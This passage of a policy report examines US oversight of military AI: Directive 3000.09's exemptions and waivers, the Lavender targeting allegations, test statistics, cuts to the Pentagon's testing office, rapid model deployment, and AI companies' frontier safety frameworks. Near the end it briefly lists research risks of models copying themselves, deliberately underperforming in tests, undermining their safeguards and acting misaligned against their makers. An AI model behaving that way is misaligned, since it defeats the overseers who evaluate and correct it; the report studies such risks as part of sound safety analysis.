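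| Software that attacks computer networks by itself | No | No |
| Unarmed surveillance drone | No | No |
| Software that suggests targets, if the Pentagon does not class it as a weapon system | No | No |

The exemption for defending robots dates from 2023. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" could cover almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory. He gave the example of a robot dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous cannon for self-defence. If it wandered near a tank formation, it could fight without senior approval as long as it didn't target people, though the article points out that tanks usually have people inside.

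The 2023 text also extended the exemption for missile defences to networked weapons located away from the base or ship they protect. Breaking Defense concluded that such a weapon could still fire if its link to a distant supervisor failed. That reading may go further than the exemption allows, since the exemption requires a design that lets operators intervene. But the danger is real, because Patriot anti-missile launchers fired in error in 2003, and defences of that kind have been exempt since the first version of the directive.

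The senior review also doesn't cover early research, as Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the directive, confirmed in January 2023. At that time, the most advanced American autonomous weapons were still experiments. But a service can't avoid the fielding review by calling a weapon a prototype, because "fielding" includes prototypes that go into operational use.

Systems excluded from the directive can still be reviewed. Lawyers can review cyber weapons under other rules, for example. But only the senior review requires the same few people to consider the law, the test results, the training and the plan for using the weapon together, so an excluded system may pass through several offices without anyone having to do that.

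### The waiver

The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need" at the request of any one of the four officials who give the approvals. Two people can therefore bypass a procedure that otherwise needs three signatures at each stage. The directive doesn't define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts.

The waiver covers the approvals and the checklists that go with them, but not the separate rules on testing or each service's duty to hold a legal review. A waived weapon should therefore still have been tested and legally reviewed, but no senior official has to confirm that it was.

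There is a reasonable case for having a waiver. If an enemy's drones are killing soldiers every day, delay also kills people, and a weapon with a modest error rate could be the safer choice. But officials could make the same argument in almost any war, and the officials making it are those whose forces want the weapon, so it matters a great deal whether anyone else learns of the waiver.

The U.S. Congress' *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, part of the defence act for the 2026 fiscal year, requires the secretary of defence to tell the congressional defence committees about any waiver within 30 days of issuing it. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last. The requirement also covers any directive that replaces this one. Troops could use a weapon for a whole campaign before the committees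 hear about the waiver, but the notice does create a record.

No equivalent notice is required when a programme decides that its weapon is exempt. The Pentagon wants programmes to document that decision before development and again before fielding, but the documents stay inside the department. A service that wanted to avoid scrutiny would therefore do better to claim an exemption by calling its weapon defensive than to ask for a waiver.

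### The record

In March 2019, more than six years after the directive took effect, a Pentagon spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". Breaking Defense suggested that either no programme had yet had the features that require a review, or the Pentagon had waived the review for any that did. The first explanation seems more likely, because long-established defences such as Patriot were exempt and newer weapons were still experimental. Either way, there were no completed reviews by which to judge the process.

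After the 2023 revision, officials stopped answering questions about reviews. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes months of requests, to which the department replied that it couldn't comment on any particular weapon. In August 2023 one senior official said "We have started that process" but added that the details were classified. This suggests that reviews had begun, but it doesn't show how many there were or whether any weapon failed. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials had still not publicly confirmed by March 2026 whether the United States had lethal autonomous weapons or was developing them.

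Under the defence act for 2025, the secretary must report to the defence committees every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2026 act requires the report to cover legal reviews too. Members of those committees may therefore know which weapons have passed, but the public record has no confirmed example of a weapon that the senior review approved, changed or rejected.

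There is a little more evidence about how programmes treat the Pentagon's wider AI principles, which the directive requires weapons to follow. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported on ten military AI projects, including some for identifying targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the results of the GAO's survey of one official from each project. Six officials said that their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said that their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's "responsible AI" tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The Pentagon's office for teaching these principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts. The sample was small, at ten of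 more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Even so, the uncertainty about monitoring is a bad sign, because monitoring is one of the things that senior officials must verify before they approve an autonomous weapon.

The rules are now being revised. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, citing The Washington Post, reported that the new version had not come out by late September, and there appears to have been no public report of its release by early December. An earlier law requires the secretary to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain it, so they should learn of a new version even if the Pentagon doesn't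 publish it.

It is therefore unclear what the update will change. The memorandum directs the Pentagon to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to make AI reliable, controllable and lawful. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system, and a weapon could meet that definition without a person approving its targets. Other recent orders favour speed. For example, a September memo gives lawyers ten days to review counter-drone weapons, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Several Democrats in Congress fear that the administration will weaken human control, and a Senate committee has approved its own rules, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

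Horowitz, who was responsible for revising the directive in 2022, told NOTUS that he is less worried because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He is probably right that it does, but that interest protects civilians only from malfunctions. A commander who picks the wrong targets, or unlawful ones, also wants a reliable weapon. Horowitz himself thinks Congress should put into law the central role of people in decisions to use force.

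### Targets chosen by software that is not a weapon

Israel's war in Gaza provides the best-known case of software that influences who is killed without itself being a weapon. The Israeli military uses a system called the Gospel to recommend buildings for attack. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, on another system, Lavender, which rated how likely individuals were to belong to armed groups. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said Lavender had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They also said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man, although the army knew from a sample that about one in ten of the system's choices was wrong.

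If these figures are right, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. A single officer spending 20 seconds on each name could have reviewed the whole list in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks.

The army rejected this account and denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom troops could attack. It said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the requirements of international law.

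In both accounts people approved the strikes, but the accounts differ on whether those people made a real check first. The army could largely settle this by publishing how long officers took to review suggestions and how many they refused. Anonymous officers may exaggerate or know only their own unit, but six of them described similar practices, which is hard to dismiss. The scale of Israel's use of AI is less in doubt. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that the military used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between October 2023 and the end of 2025.

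A weapons review would probably not have caught the problem. Israel has not joined Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 doesn't bind it, and it has published no review of either system. A state that is bound could argue that a database is not a weapon, but the article also covers a new "means or method of warfare", and choosing thousands of people to bomb by computer score is arguably a method. A lawyer who accepted that would still have to decide what normal use was. On the army's account, it included an independent check of every name, so the lawyer would have approved a procedure that, according to the officers, hardly anyone followed.

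The American directive probably would not have required senior approval for Lavender either. If the Pentagon treated Lavender as software that is not a weapon system, none of the directive's rules would apply. If it treated Lavender as part of a weapon system, the rules on testing and clear screens would apply, which would be a real gain. But the directive counts suggesting and ranking targets as semi-autonomous functions, as long as the operator makes the decision, and it exempts semi-autonomous weapons from approval by the three officials. The same applies to Maven, the targeting software that the Pentagon used in its 2026 campaign against Iran, as long as people approve the targets.

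*Defining Autonomy* (July 2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, observes that the Pentagon applies the word "autonomous" to the drone or missile, while the software commanding it may choose the target. The paper proposes a new definition that would count any "agent" as an autonomous weapon system if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it sits in a munition or runs on a server. This would close a gap, because software that sends drones to attack by itself does what the current definition describes.

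It wouldn't cover Lavender, though, because an officer had to authorise each strike, however quickly. The same paper suggests more broadly that any agent whose actions "can lead to a kill" would be covered. That wording would include Lavender, but also a program that schedules fuel deliveries to bombers, and three of the Pentagon's most senior officials could not review everything of that kind. The directive sorts systems by whether a person intervenes, but the accusation about Lavender is that people intervened and it made little difference.

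International talks came close to addressing this in 2026. A draft framework under the UN convention on conventional weapons would have required people to review AI-identified military targets before an attack. According to IANS, American and Russian diplomats had that provision removed in Geneva in September, along with a requirement that autonomous weapons be "predictable" and "reliable". Under the remaining text, complying with international law still requires human control and judgment. In November nearly 100 countries pushed for binding rules soon, but the talks require unanimity, and the United States, Israel and Russia objected. Participants gave themselves two more years to propose rules, which may turn out to be optional, according to Mother Jones.

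## Military testing before fielding and the waiving of requirements

Lawyers and senior officials who review a weapon rely on test results, so their reviews can be no better than the trials. American law has long required realistic trials of the biggest weapon programmes, and an independent office in the Pentagon checks those trials. Since May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has cut that office to a fraction of its size and created a board that can waive requirements not set by law. He has also told his staff to make new AI models available within 30 days of their public release.

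### Trying out the machine, then the people who use it

In developmental testing, engineers check whether a system meets its specification. To test the hypothetical classifier that labels vehicles in drone video, they would run it on thousands of clips whose contents they already know and count the wrong labels. They control the lighting, the camera and the data link, and when something breaks they fix it and start again.

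In operational testing, ordinary troops use the system in conditions as close to war as the testers can arrange. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a Washington watchdog group, explains that these trials assess whether a weapon will be useful in combat, not only whether it meets its technical specifications. Testers might give the classifier to a tired crew at night, jam the video link, and have another unit play the enemy and hide its trucks under trees. This would measure the error rate of the crew and the software together, which could be very different from that of the software alone.

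Operational testers can time how long an officer looks at each target and count how many the officer refuses. When safety engineers classify software, they have to guess how officers will review targets, and weapons lawyers usually rely on the manual for this. An operational test can therefore reveal operator error but not misuse by the owner, because the troops in a trial follow the service's own plan for using the system, and no service plans a trial in which the commander picks unlawful targets.

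The Pentagon's test director reports on a weapon's effectiveness (whether it does its job), suitability (whether troops can keep it working and use it safely), survivability (whether it survives attack) and lethality (whether it destroys what it hits). Harm to civilians isn't a separate category, though some of it would appear under effectiveness if the crew kept hitting the wrong targets.

### What a clean test record proves

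Suppose testers run n trials and see no failure. If the true failure rate is p, and the trials are independent, the chance of that clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians often ask which rate would make a clean record only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If n tests produce no failures, testers can rule out failure rates above 3/n with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p.

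| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Average failures at that rate in 13,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 130 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 13 |
| 39,000 | 1 in 13,000 | 1 |

*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the United States carried out 13,000 strikes against Iran in 38 days in 2026. After 3,000 trials without a failure, a programme could still expect anywhere from zero to 13 failures in a war of that size, and the trials can't show where in that range the true number lies.

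The rule gives optimistic results because it assumes that the trials resemble wartime conditions, that each trial adds new information, and that somebody knows the right answer every time. Three thousand clips from one flight over one desert provide far less information than 3,000 independent trials. The right answer is easy to know when the testers parked the truck themselves, but much harder when the software's task is to identify whether a man belongs to a militia.

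Testers also need a system whose true failure rate is well below the rate they want to demonstrate. If the classifier fails on one in 10,000 vehicles, a test of 30,000 vehicles will produce three failures on average, and only about one such test in 20 will produce none.

When a supplier replaces the model, the count of trials has to start again. The old trials are still some evidence about the new version, but nobody has a reliable way to say how much.

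### The office that checks the tests

The armed services run most of the trials. The staff of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversee the planning and the testing and report the results to the secretary of defence and to Congress. The director cannot cancel a programme.

Congress created the Pentagon's operational testing office in 1983 so that someone other than a weapon's builders and buyers would judge it. In an August 2026 letter released by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), members of the armed services committees traced the office's creation to two scandals, one over M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and the other over the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun that failed its tests.

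On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader (Military Times, 2025). In his memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), he blamed "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" for slowing the delivery of weapons. He expected the cuts to save $300 million a year.

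The reduction to 30 civilians was a cut of between 63% and 76%, depending on the starting figure. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the GAO counted 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled. A table in the GAO's audit, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), lists posts by area of warfare and adds up to only 89. Before the cut, a defence official had put the number of civilians at 82. The office had recovered to 45 posts by January 2026.

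The number of programmes that the office oversees fell too, from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) lists innocent reasons for the drop, such as finished tests, cancelled programmes and mergers, but also decisions by the office that it no longer needed to oversee some programmes. POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* notes that the Army's new rifle was among the programmes dropped, although the office was created partly because of an earlier rifle.

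The remaining staff told the GAO that they had more programmes to cover, some in kinds of warfare they didn't know, and that this made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. Electronic warfare was one of the areas where they lacked expertise. The order also stopped work by a contractor that held the test data, and the staff had trouble accessing the data for about two months.

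The auditors found a risk but did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with an undetected fault. Their finding is weaker than some of the political language about the cuts. But this office's job is to find and record such faults, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence that there are none after the cuts than it was before.

Coverage of AI may be thinnest on the middle tier of acquisition, a fast purchasing route that lets programmes skip many of the usual steps. In February 2026 the director was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 such programmes, although Congress had provided $10.6 million in 2024 to widen that oversight. The GAO reported that staff feared the services could choose this route to avoid the realistic trials that the law requires of major programmes, and it suggested that Congress consider an explicit rule.

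The Pentagon also plans to cut the director's budget. Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), an April budget document, lists $336 million for the director's account in 2026 and a request of $112 million for 2027, a cut of two-thirds. (The Pentagon has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.) Over the same period, planned spending on all military research, development and testing rises from $210 billion to $344 billion, so the director's share would fall from about one dollar in 630 to one in 3,060. These figures cover only the independent check on testing, since the services have separate budgets for their own tests.

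Congress has resisted mildly. The defence act for 2026 requires the secretary to request enough money for the director to do the job. Appropriators also praised the office in a statement that Capaccio, a Bloomberg reporter, described as a warning shot without legal force. But in June the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) published a draft spending bill that would give the director $127 million, only $15 million more than Hegseth's department requested.

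On 30 July 2026 the director, Amy Henninger, moved 25 years of unclassified annual reports on test results from public view to a network that only holders of a military access card can use. The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026) quotes the Pentagon's explanation that an adversary could use AI to combine scattered facts into a detailed picture of American weaknesses. That danger is real, and AI does make such work easier. But the law requires an unclassified version for Congress that needs no controls on distribution, and the letter's signatories argue that Congress always meant the public to read it. Pentagon officials had withdrawn the reports once before, after the attacks of September 2001, but only briefly, and they still gave printed copies to news organisations.

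There was a case for reform. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, former senior officials said the cuts could speed up fielding, but with less independent oversight. The GAO had reported in December 2025 that Pentagon test policies often failed to involve testers early. Testers who arrive after the design is settled can only report problems when they are expensive to fix. The obvious remedy, involving them sooner, requires more testers.

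### Thirty days to deploy a model

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026). He listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to be eliminated, along with slow contracting and hiring, and set up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

The board can't waive the operational tests that Congress wrote into law for major programmes. Hazard scoring under MIL-STD-882 and the testing rules in Directive 3000.09 are department policy, so on a plain reading the board could waive either. Congress must be notified of waivers under the directive, but it's unclear whether a waiver by the board would trigger that notice. Hegseth's strategy doesn't require the board to publish its decisions.

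The strategy also tells the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of public release. Speed is to be a "primary procurement criterion". Automated testing could easily complete in a month the 3,000 trials that rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000. Running 39,000 trials is harder if people have to judge the answers. At five minutes each, judging the answers for one model and one use would take 3,250 hours, or about 20 people working full time for the month.

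One Pentagon project is to give three million military and civilian staff access to commercial models. Another is to build AI agents for tasks from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", meaning the steps from finding a target to attacking it. The 30-day rule applies equally to both. In May the Pentagon increased the number of approved suppliers of advanced models on its most secret networks from one to eight, but Kane and Chaudhry write that it has not expanded its evaluation staff or facilities to match.

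Companies test their models before release, so the Pentagon has some evidence to start from. This is a fair defense of the rule for a model that drafts letters but a poor one for a model that ranks targets, because a company's general tests contain little about which vehicles in a given region are ambulances. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a benchmark on which models gave invented answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are probably better, but the range of results supports Khlaaf and Myers West's demand that assessors start from a model's intended use.

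Hegseth justified the pace by writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He didn't define alignment. In AI research it means that a model pursues what its makers or users intend, and most readers would read it that way here, though in a passage about bureaucracy it could also mean agreement between offices. In either sense, he compared two risks without giving the probability or severity of either. He may be right for some systems, but nobody could check the claim or find out which systems it fails for.

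When Hegseth announced the Pentagon's purchasing reforms in November 2025, he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The trade is sensible if acquisition risk means wasted money and cancelled projects. But a fault that testers would have caught becomes an operational risk once the system is in use, endangering troops and the people who live near them.

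Kane and Chaudhry criticize the strategy but call the board's removal of many non-statutory barriers long overdue. They also report that the Pentagon missed its July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects and said nothing about their status. Cutting requirements evidently wasn't enough to produce working systems on time.

### Assurance in the presidential memorandum

President Trump's June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, replaced a Biden-era text on AI in national security. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes this as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. It is right about the emphasis, but the memorandum also has a section on assurance, which the White House made one of its four pillars.

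Under that pillar, AI systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must test them. "Reliable" means that a system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions. "Robust" means that it keeps performing in varied circumstances, including ones outside its intended operating conditions. Patriot did not meet this definition of robustness in 2003. Robustness is hard to test because operational testers can sample the conditions they expect but can only guess at the others.

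The memorandum gave the director of national intelligence and the Pentagon, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI. The methods were then to be published only "where appropriate". The memorandum also calls for an AI test range, if Congress funds it.

Kane and Chaudhry object that the president's memorandum names no office responsible for assurance and provides no money for it, while requiring agencies to deploy new models within a month. They are right about the money. Their claim about responsibility is slightly overstated, because the memorandum does name officials to write the test methods, though it names nobody to make sure that a particular system passes before troops use it. The one-month deadline comes from Hegseth's strategy, whereas the memorandum calls for the newest models "without delay".

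One clause that could help testers a good deal requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify a system troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The White House presented this as protection against suppliers who might switch a system off, but it would also stop a supplier from quietly replacing the version testers had examined. Each approval would be a natural time to repeat the tests, though with a new model due every month or so, officials would be under pressure to approve quickly.

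The tests in the memorandum are meant to establish confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability, which are mostly the qualities of a secure computer network. Software that reliably finds the people on a target list could pass all of these tests, even if some of those people should not be on the list.

### Faster approval for weapons against drones

Hegseth signed another memo on 28 September 2026, on equipment for detecting and stopping hostile drones. The argument for hurrying is strong. American bases at home reported 230 drone incursions between September 2023 and September 2024 and about 420 over the next year, according to Breaking Defense (2026). In January, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General called for urgent action in *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026).

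According to ExecutiveGov, the memo limits legal reviews to ten days once the lawyers have the information they need, and it forbids a service to repeat a safety review for the same system and the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. When tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, officials will issue interim approvals and finish the paperwork later. They must also count delay as a risk. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* that a joint task force will keep a shared store of hazard assessments for every service.

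Most of this is reasonable. If the Army has measured how far a jammer disrupts aircraft radios, the Air Force gains nothing by measuring it again. The difficulty is deciding what counts as the "same use". A jammer does the same job on a remote desert range and beside a city airport, but beside the airport it could endanger airliners. Someone has to recognize that this change in surroundings is material, and now has to do so by a deadline.

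An official who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force. ExecutiveGov's account mentions no similar duty for an official who approves one. If approval requires less paperwork, officials may be more inclined to approve requests.

A case from Texas shows what a fast approval can miss. In February 2026 border officers at Fort Bliss, an Army post beside El Paso, fired a Pentagon laser at what they took for drug cartel drones. They were metallic party balloons. Hegseth had approved the loan of the laser a month earlier, and nobody had coordinated its use with the Federal Aviation Administration, which then briefly closed the airspace around El Paso's airport, according to The Cipher Brief. Nothing in the account suggests that the laser malfunctioned. A developmental test would have passed it, while a realistic trial with border officers, balloons and an airport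 nearby might have exposed both the misidentification and the missing phone call. (Some of the 420 incursions may have been balloons too.)

In *Joint Interagency Task Force Marks 6 Months With Accelerated Delivery* (2026), Joint Interagency Task Force 401 claimed to have demonstrated that "speed and accountability can coexist". In March it adopted standard guidelines for testing counter-drone equipment, but an outside check on those guidelines is less certain. In April the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General announced a review of whether the services were following the task force's rules on testing, buying and using such equipment. Seven weeks later the office changed the subject to whether the systems work together and retitled the review *Evaluation of the Interoperability of DoW Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems (C-UAS)* (2026).

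### What happened in use

The American Patriot air-defence system is a well-documented example of a weapon that succeeded at its main task but also killed friendly aircrew. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew. Ten days later another Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the system had run largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust its software. The panel reasoned that, with about 41,000 coalition sorties and some 60 Patriot units in the region, even a very rare error could be expected to kill someone.

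Patriot had been in use since the 1980s, so nobody had rushed it into service. But its designers had prepared for large numbers of enemy missiles, and in 2003 most of what was flying was friendly aircraft. The panel also found that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft had performed badly in many earlier exercises and that no one had fixed it. Operational testing had produced enough evidence, but the people who received it didn't act on it. The test director's independence matters because a public report makes a known fault harder to ignore.

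Anduril, an American company that makes autonomous weapons, is a newer and more disputed example. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that more than a dozen drone boats using the company's software had failed in a Navy exercise off California that May, and that sailors had warned of a danger to life. It also reported that a test of an Anduril drone interceptor had started a fire in Oregon, and that Ukrainian troops had stopped using the company's Altius attack drones because they crashed and missed their targets. Anduril replied that failures are a normal part of developing weapons and that it tests hard in order to find them.

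The company's argument about the exercises is stronger than its critics'. When a boat stops during a trial, its engineers learn of a fault they can fix, and a programme that never fails a test is probably running easy tests. The argument doesn't cover Ukraine, where soldiers found the faults while they were relying on the drones.

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, is the largest case. During the 2026 campaign against Iran, American commanders used it with Claude, Anthropic's language model, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, according to Kane and Chaudhry. Citing a book on the programme, they give a later rate of 5,000 in a single day, or one every 17 seconds. Analysts work in parallel, so each can spend longer than that on a target, but only if the number of analysts grows as fast as the number of targets.

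These figures measure speed and include no count of wrong targets, so nobody can calculate an error rate from them. A person approved the targets, so a mistake by Maven would lead to a mistaken strike only if the reviewer missed it. Estimating how often that happens would require an operational trial with real crews working at the real pace. Investigators could also examine each strike afterward, but the Pentagon had few civilian-harm staff left to do so.

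### When waiting costs more

A fair comparison between testing a system and fielding it untested has to count the deaths that delay causes. In an invented example, a new jammer would save two soldiers a month and a full operational test would take three months, so waiting for the test would lead to six deaths. There is a 20% chance that the jammer has a fault that the test would catch and that would otherwise kill 20 people before anyone traced it. Skipping the test would therefore cause four deaths on average, and the commander should field the jammer without it. If the fault could bring down an airliner and kill 50 people, skipping the test would cause ten deaths on average, and the commander should test first. The two choices are equal if the fault would kill 30 people.

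Much of the dispute over speed depends on estimates like these, which Hegseth's strategy doesn't include and his critics rarely offer. The commander who decides when to field a system commands the soldiers who die because of delay, but not the passengers. A commander who counts only the soldiers' deaths will therefore field the system too early, even if the arithmetic is careful.

There are also options between delay and full release. A two-week trial might catch most of the serious faults, and a base in the desert could use the jammer while testers worked out whether it was safe near an airport. The interim approvals in the September memo would allow this, provided that officials write the limits into them and end them if the tests go badly.

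The argument that urgent need justifies waiving tests is strongest where troops have no existing capability. A base with no defence against drones gains a great deal from a mediocre one. The argument is much weaker for the monthly replacement of an AI model, because troops can keep using last month's model. Testers have had longer to study that model, and operators have learned when to distrust it. Waiting only delays any improvement the new model offers, and for software that ranks targets, the Pentagon would have to test both models to know whether the new one is better.

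## Which risks AI companies choose to track

The new models that the Pentagon wants to use within 30 days have usually passed one assessment already, because the leading AI companies test their models for a few extreme dangers before selling them. Each company chooses which dangers to test for and lists them in a published policy that researchers call a frontier safety framework, "frontier" meaning the most capable models of the day. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, names twelve developers with such a policy, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA. The best-known policies concentrate on weapons, hacking and loss of control over AI, and leave most of the ordinary harms of AI products to other documents.

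### From a danger to a decision

The frameworks share a basic procedure. The company picks the risks it will track and describes how a model could contribute to a disaster in each category. For each risk, it then sets a capability threshold, the point at which a model can do something that makes the disaster more likely. Staff run tests, or "evaluations", to see whether a new model has reached the threshold. If it has, the company adds safeguards, and a senior person decides whether they are good enough.

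Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold for biological weapons if it gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making a known biological weapon. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and "counterfactual" means compared with the tools available in 2021. Testers check whether the model can help with each stage of making a weapon, from the idea to the release of the agent. They use a version that almost never refuses, because refusals would hide what the model can do. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release.

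The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI staff appointed by the chief executive or a delegate. If the model has reached High, the panel also reviews a report on safeguards such as refusals, monitoring and identity checks. The panel makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or delegate decides. A board committee can review the decision, and the board may reverse it.

Military engineers score the hazards of a system with a known use, whereas an AI company's framework starts with a model's capabilities, regardless of who uses it. OpenAI considers likelihood when it judges safeguards but doesn't publish a probability, so outsiders can't compare the risk with others.

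### The five tests at OpenAI

OpenAI tracks three categories of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and "AI self-improvement", which means AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI considers a harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

OpenAI's dollar threshold for tracking a risk is at least 20,000 times the loss that puts a hazard in the American military's worst category. A single death also puts a hazard in that category. OpenAI says it deals with many smaller harms elsewhere and wants the worst harms to get attention in proportion to their size.

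OpenAI uses five tests to decide whether to track a risk. The harm must be severe, and it must be plausible, meaning that staff can trace how AI would cause it. Staff must also be able to measure the AI ability behind the harm. The harm must be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it with the tools of 2021, at least not at the same scale or cost. Finally, it must be immediate or have no feasible remedy.

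The test for measurability can exclude severe risks. Nuclear weapons could kill more people than almost anything else, but OpenAI took them off its tracked list in April 2025. It explained that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that anyone trying to build a weapon also needs fissile material and special equipment. Nuclear risk is now a "research category", which OpenAI studies without setting a formal threshold. Other research categories include a model's ability to work alone for long periods, copy itself, deliberately underperform in tests, and undermine its safeguards.

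Each tracked category has a High and a Critical threshold. High cyber ability includes automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Critical ability includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, without human help. For self-improvement, Critical could mean producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development. OpenAI had not worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, so the 2025 text calls for halting further development until it has.

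### Why persuasion came off the list

OpenAI also used to track persuasion, the risk that a model could change people's beliefs on a large scale. It dropped the category on 15 April 2025, saying that persuasion risks didn't fit its criteria and that many of them needed society-wide solutions. It pointed to its other rules, including a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and to its investigations of influence operations. Fortune (2025) reported that safety specialists were divided over the update as a whole and that several praised the company for publishing it.

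OpenAI didn't apply the five tests to persuasion one by one, but an outsider can try. The harm is plausible. OpenAI could measure the ability, since it had rated its o1 model "Medium" for persuasion, as Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) note in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. Propaganda is old, but in 2021 nobody could hold a separate, tailored conversation with each of a million voters for very little money. If cost and scale make automated hacking "net new", they should make automated persuasion "net new" too.

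The decision therefore depends on severity and speed. Persuasion rarely kills thousands of people directly, and it works slowly, though an election is hard to undo. But OpenAI tracks self-improvement because faster research could lead to severe harm that is hard to predict, which is also an indirect path to disaster. OpenAI may have good reasons to worry more about self-improvement, but it can't reach that conclusion from the five tests without a good deal of judgment.

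### How other companies draw the list

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have chosen overlapping but different categories.

| Policy | Categories with thresholds | What counts as severe |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Known chemical or biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | The most severe potential harms, such as existential threats, with no general figure |
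| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment | "Severe scale", with no figure in the thresholds |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no threshold for cyberattacks, although OpenAI treats them as one of its three main dangers. A cyberattack that an AI system launched against its makers' wishes might count as misalignment (the pursuit of goals that nobody intended), but the policy has no separate category for criminals who use the model to hack. Anthropic says the policy is not meant to be comprehensive, and that it deals with other concerns through its rules for users and meets legal duties through separate documents.

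The policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning" and deliberately avoids a legal definition. It is more specific about novel biological weapons, where it refers to events comparable to COVID-19 or worse. It is most precise about automated research, where one trigger is AI's own work doubling the rate of AI progress. Anthropic explains that if a normal year brings a ninefold gain, doubling the rate would bring two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain.

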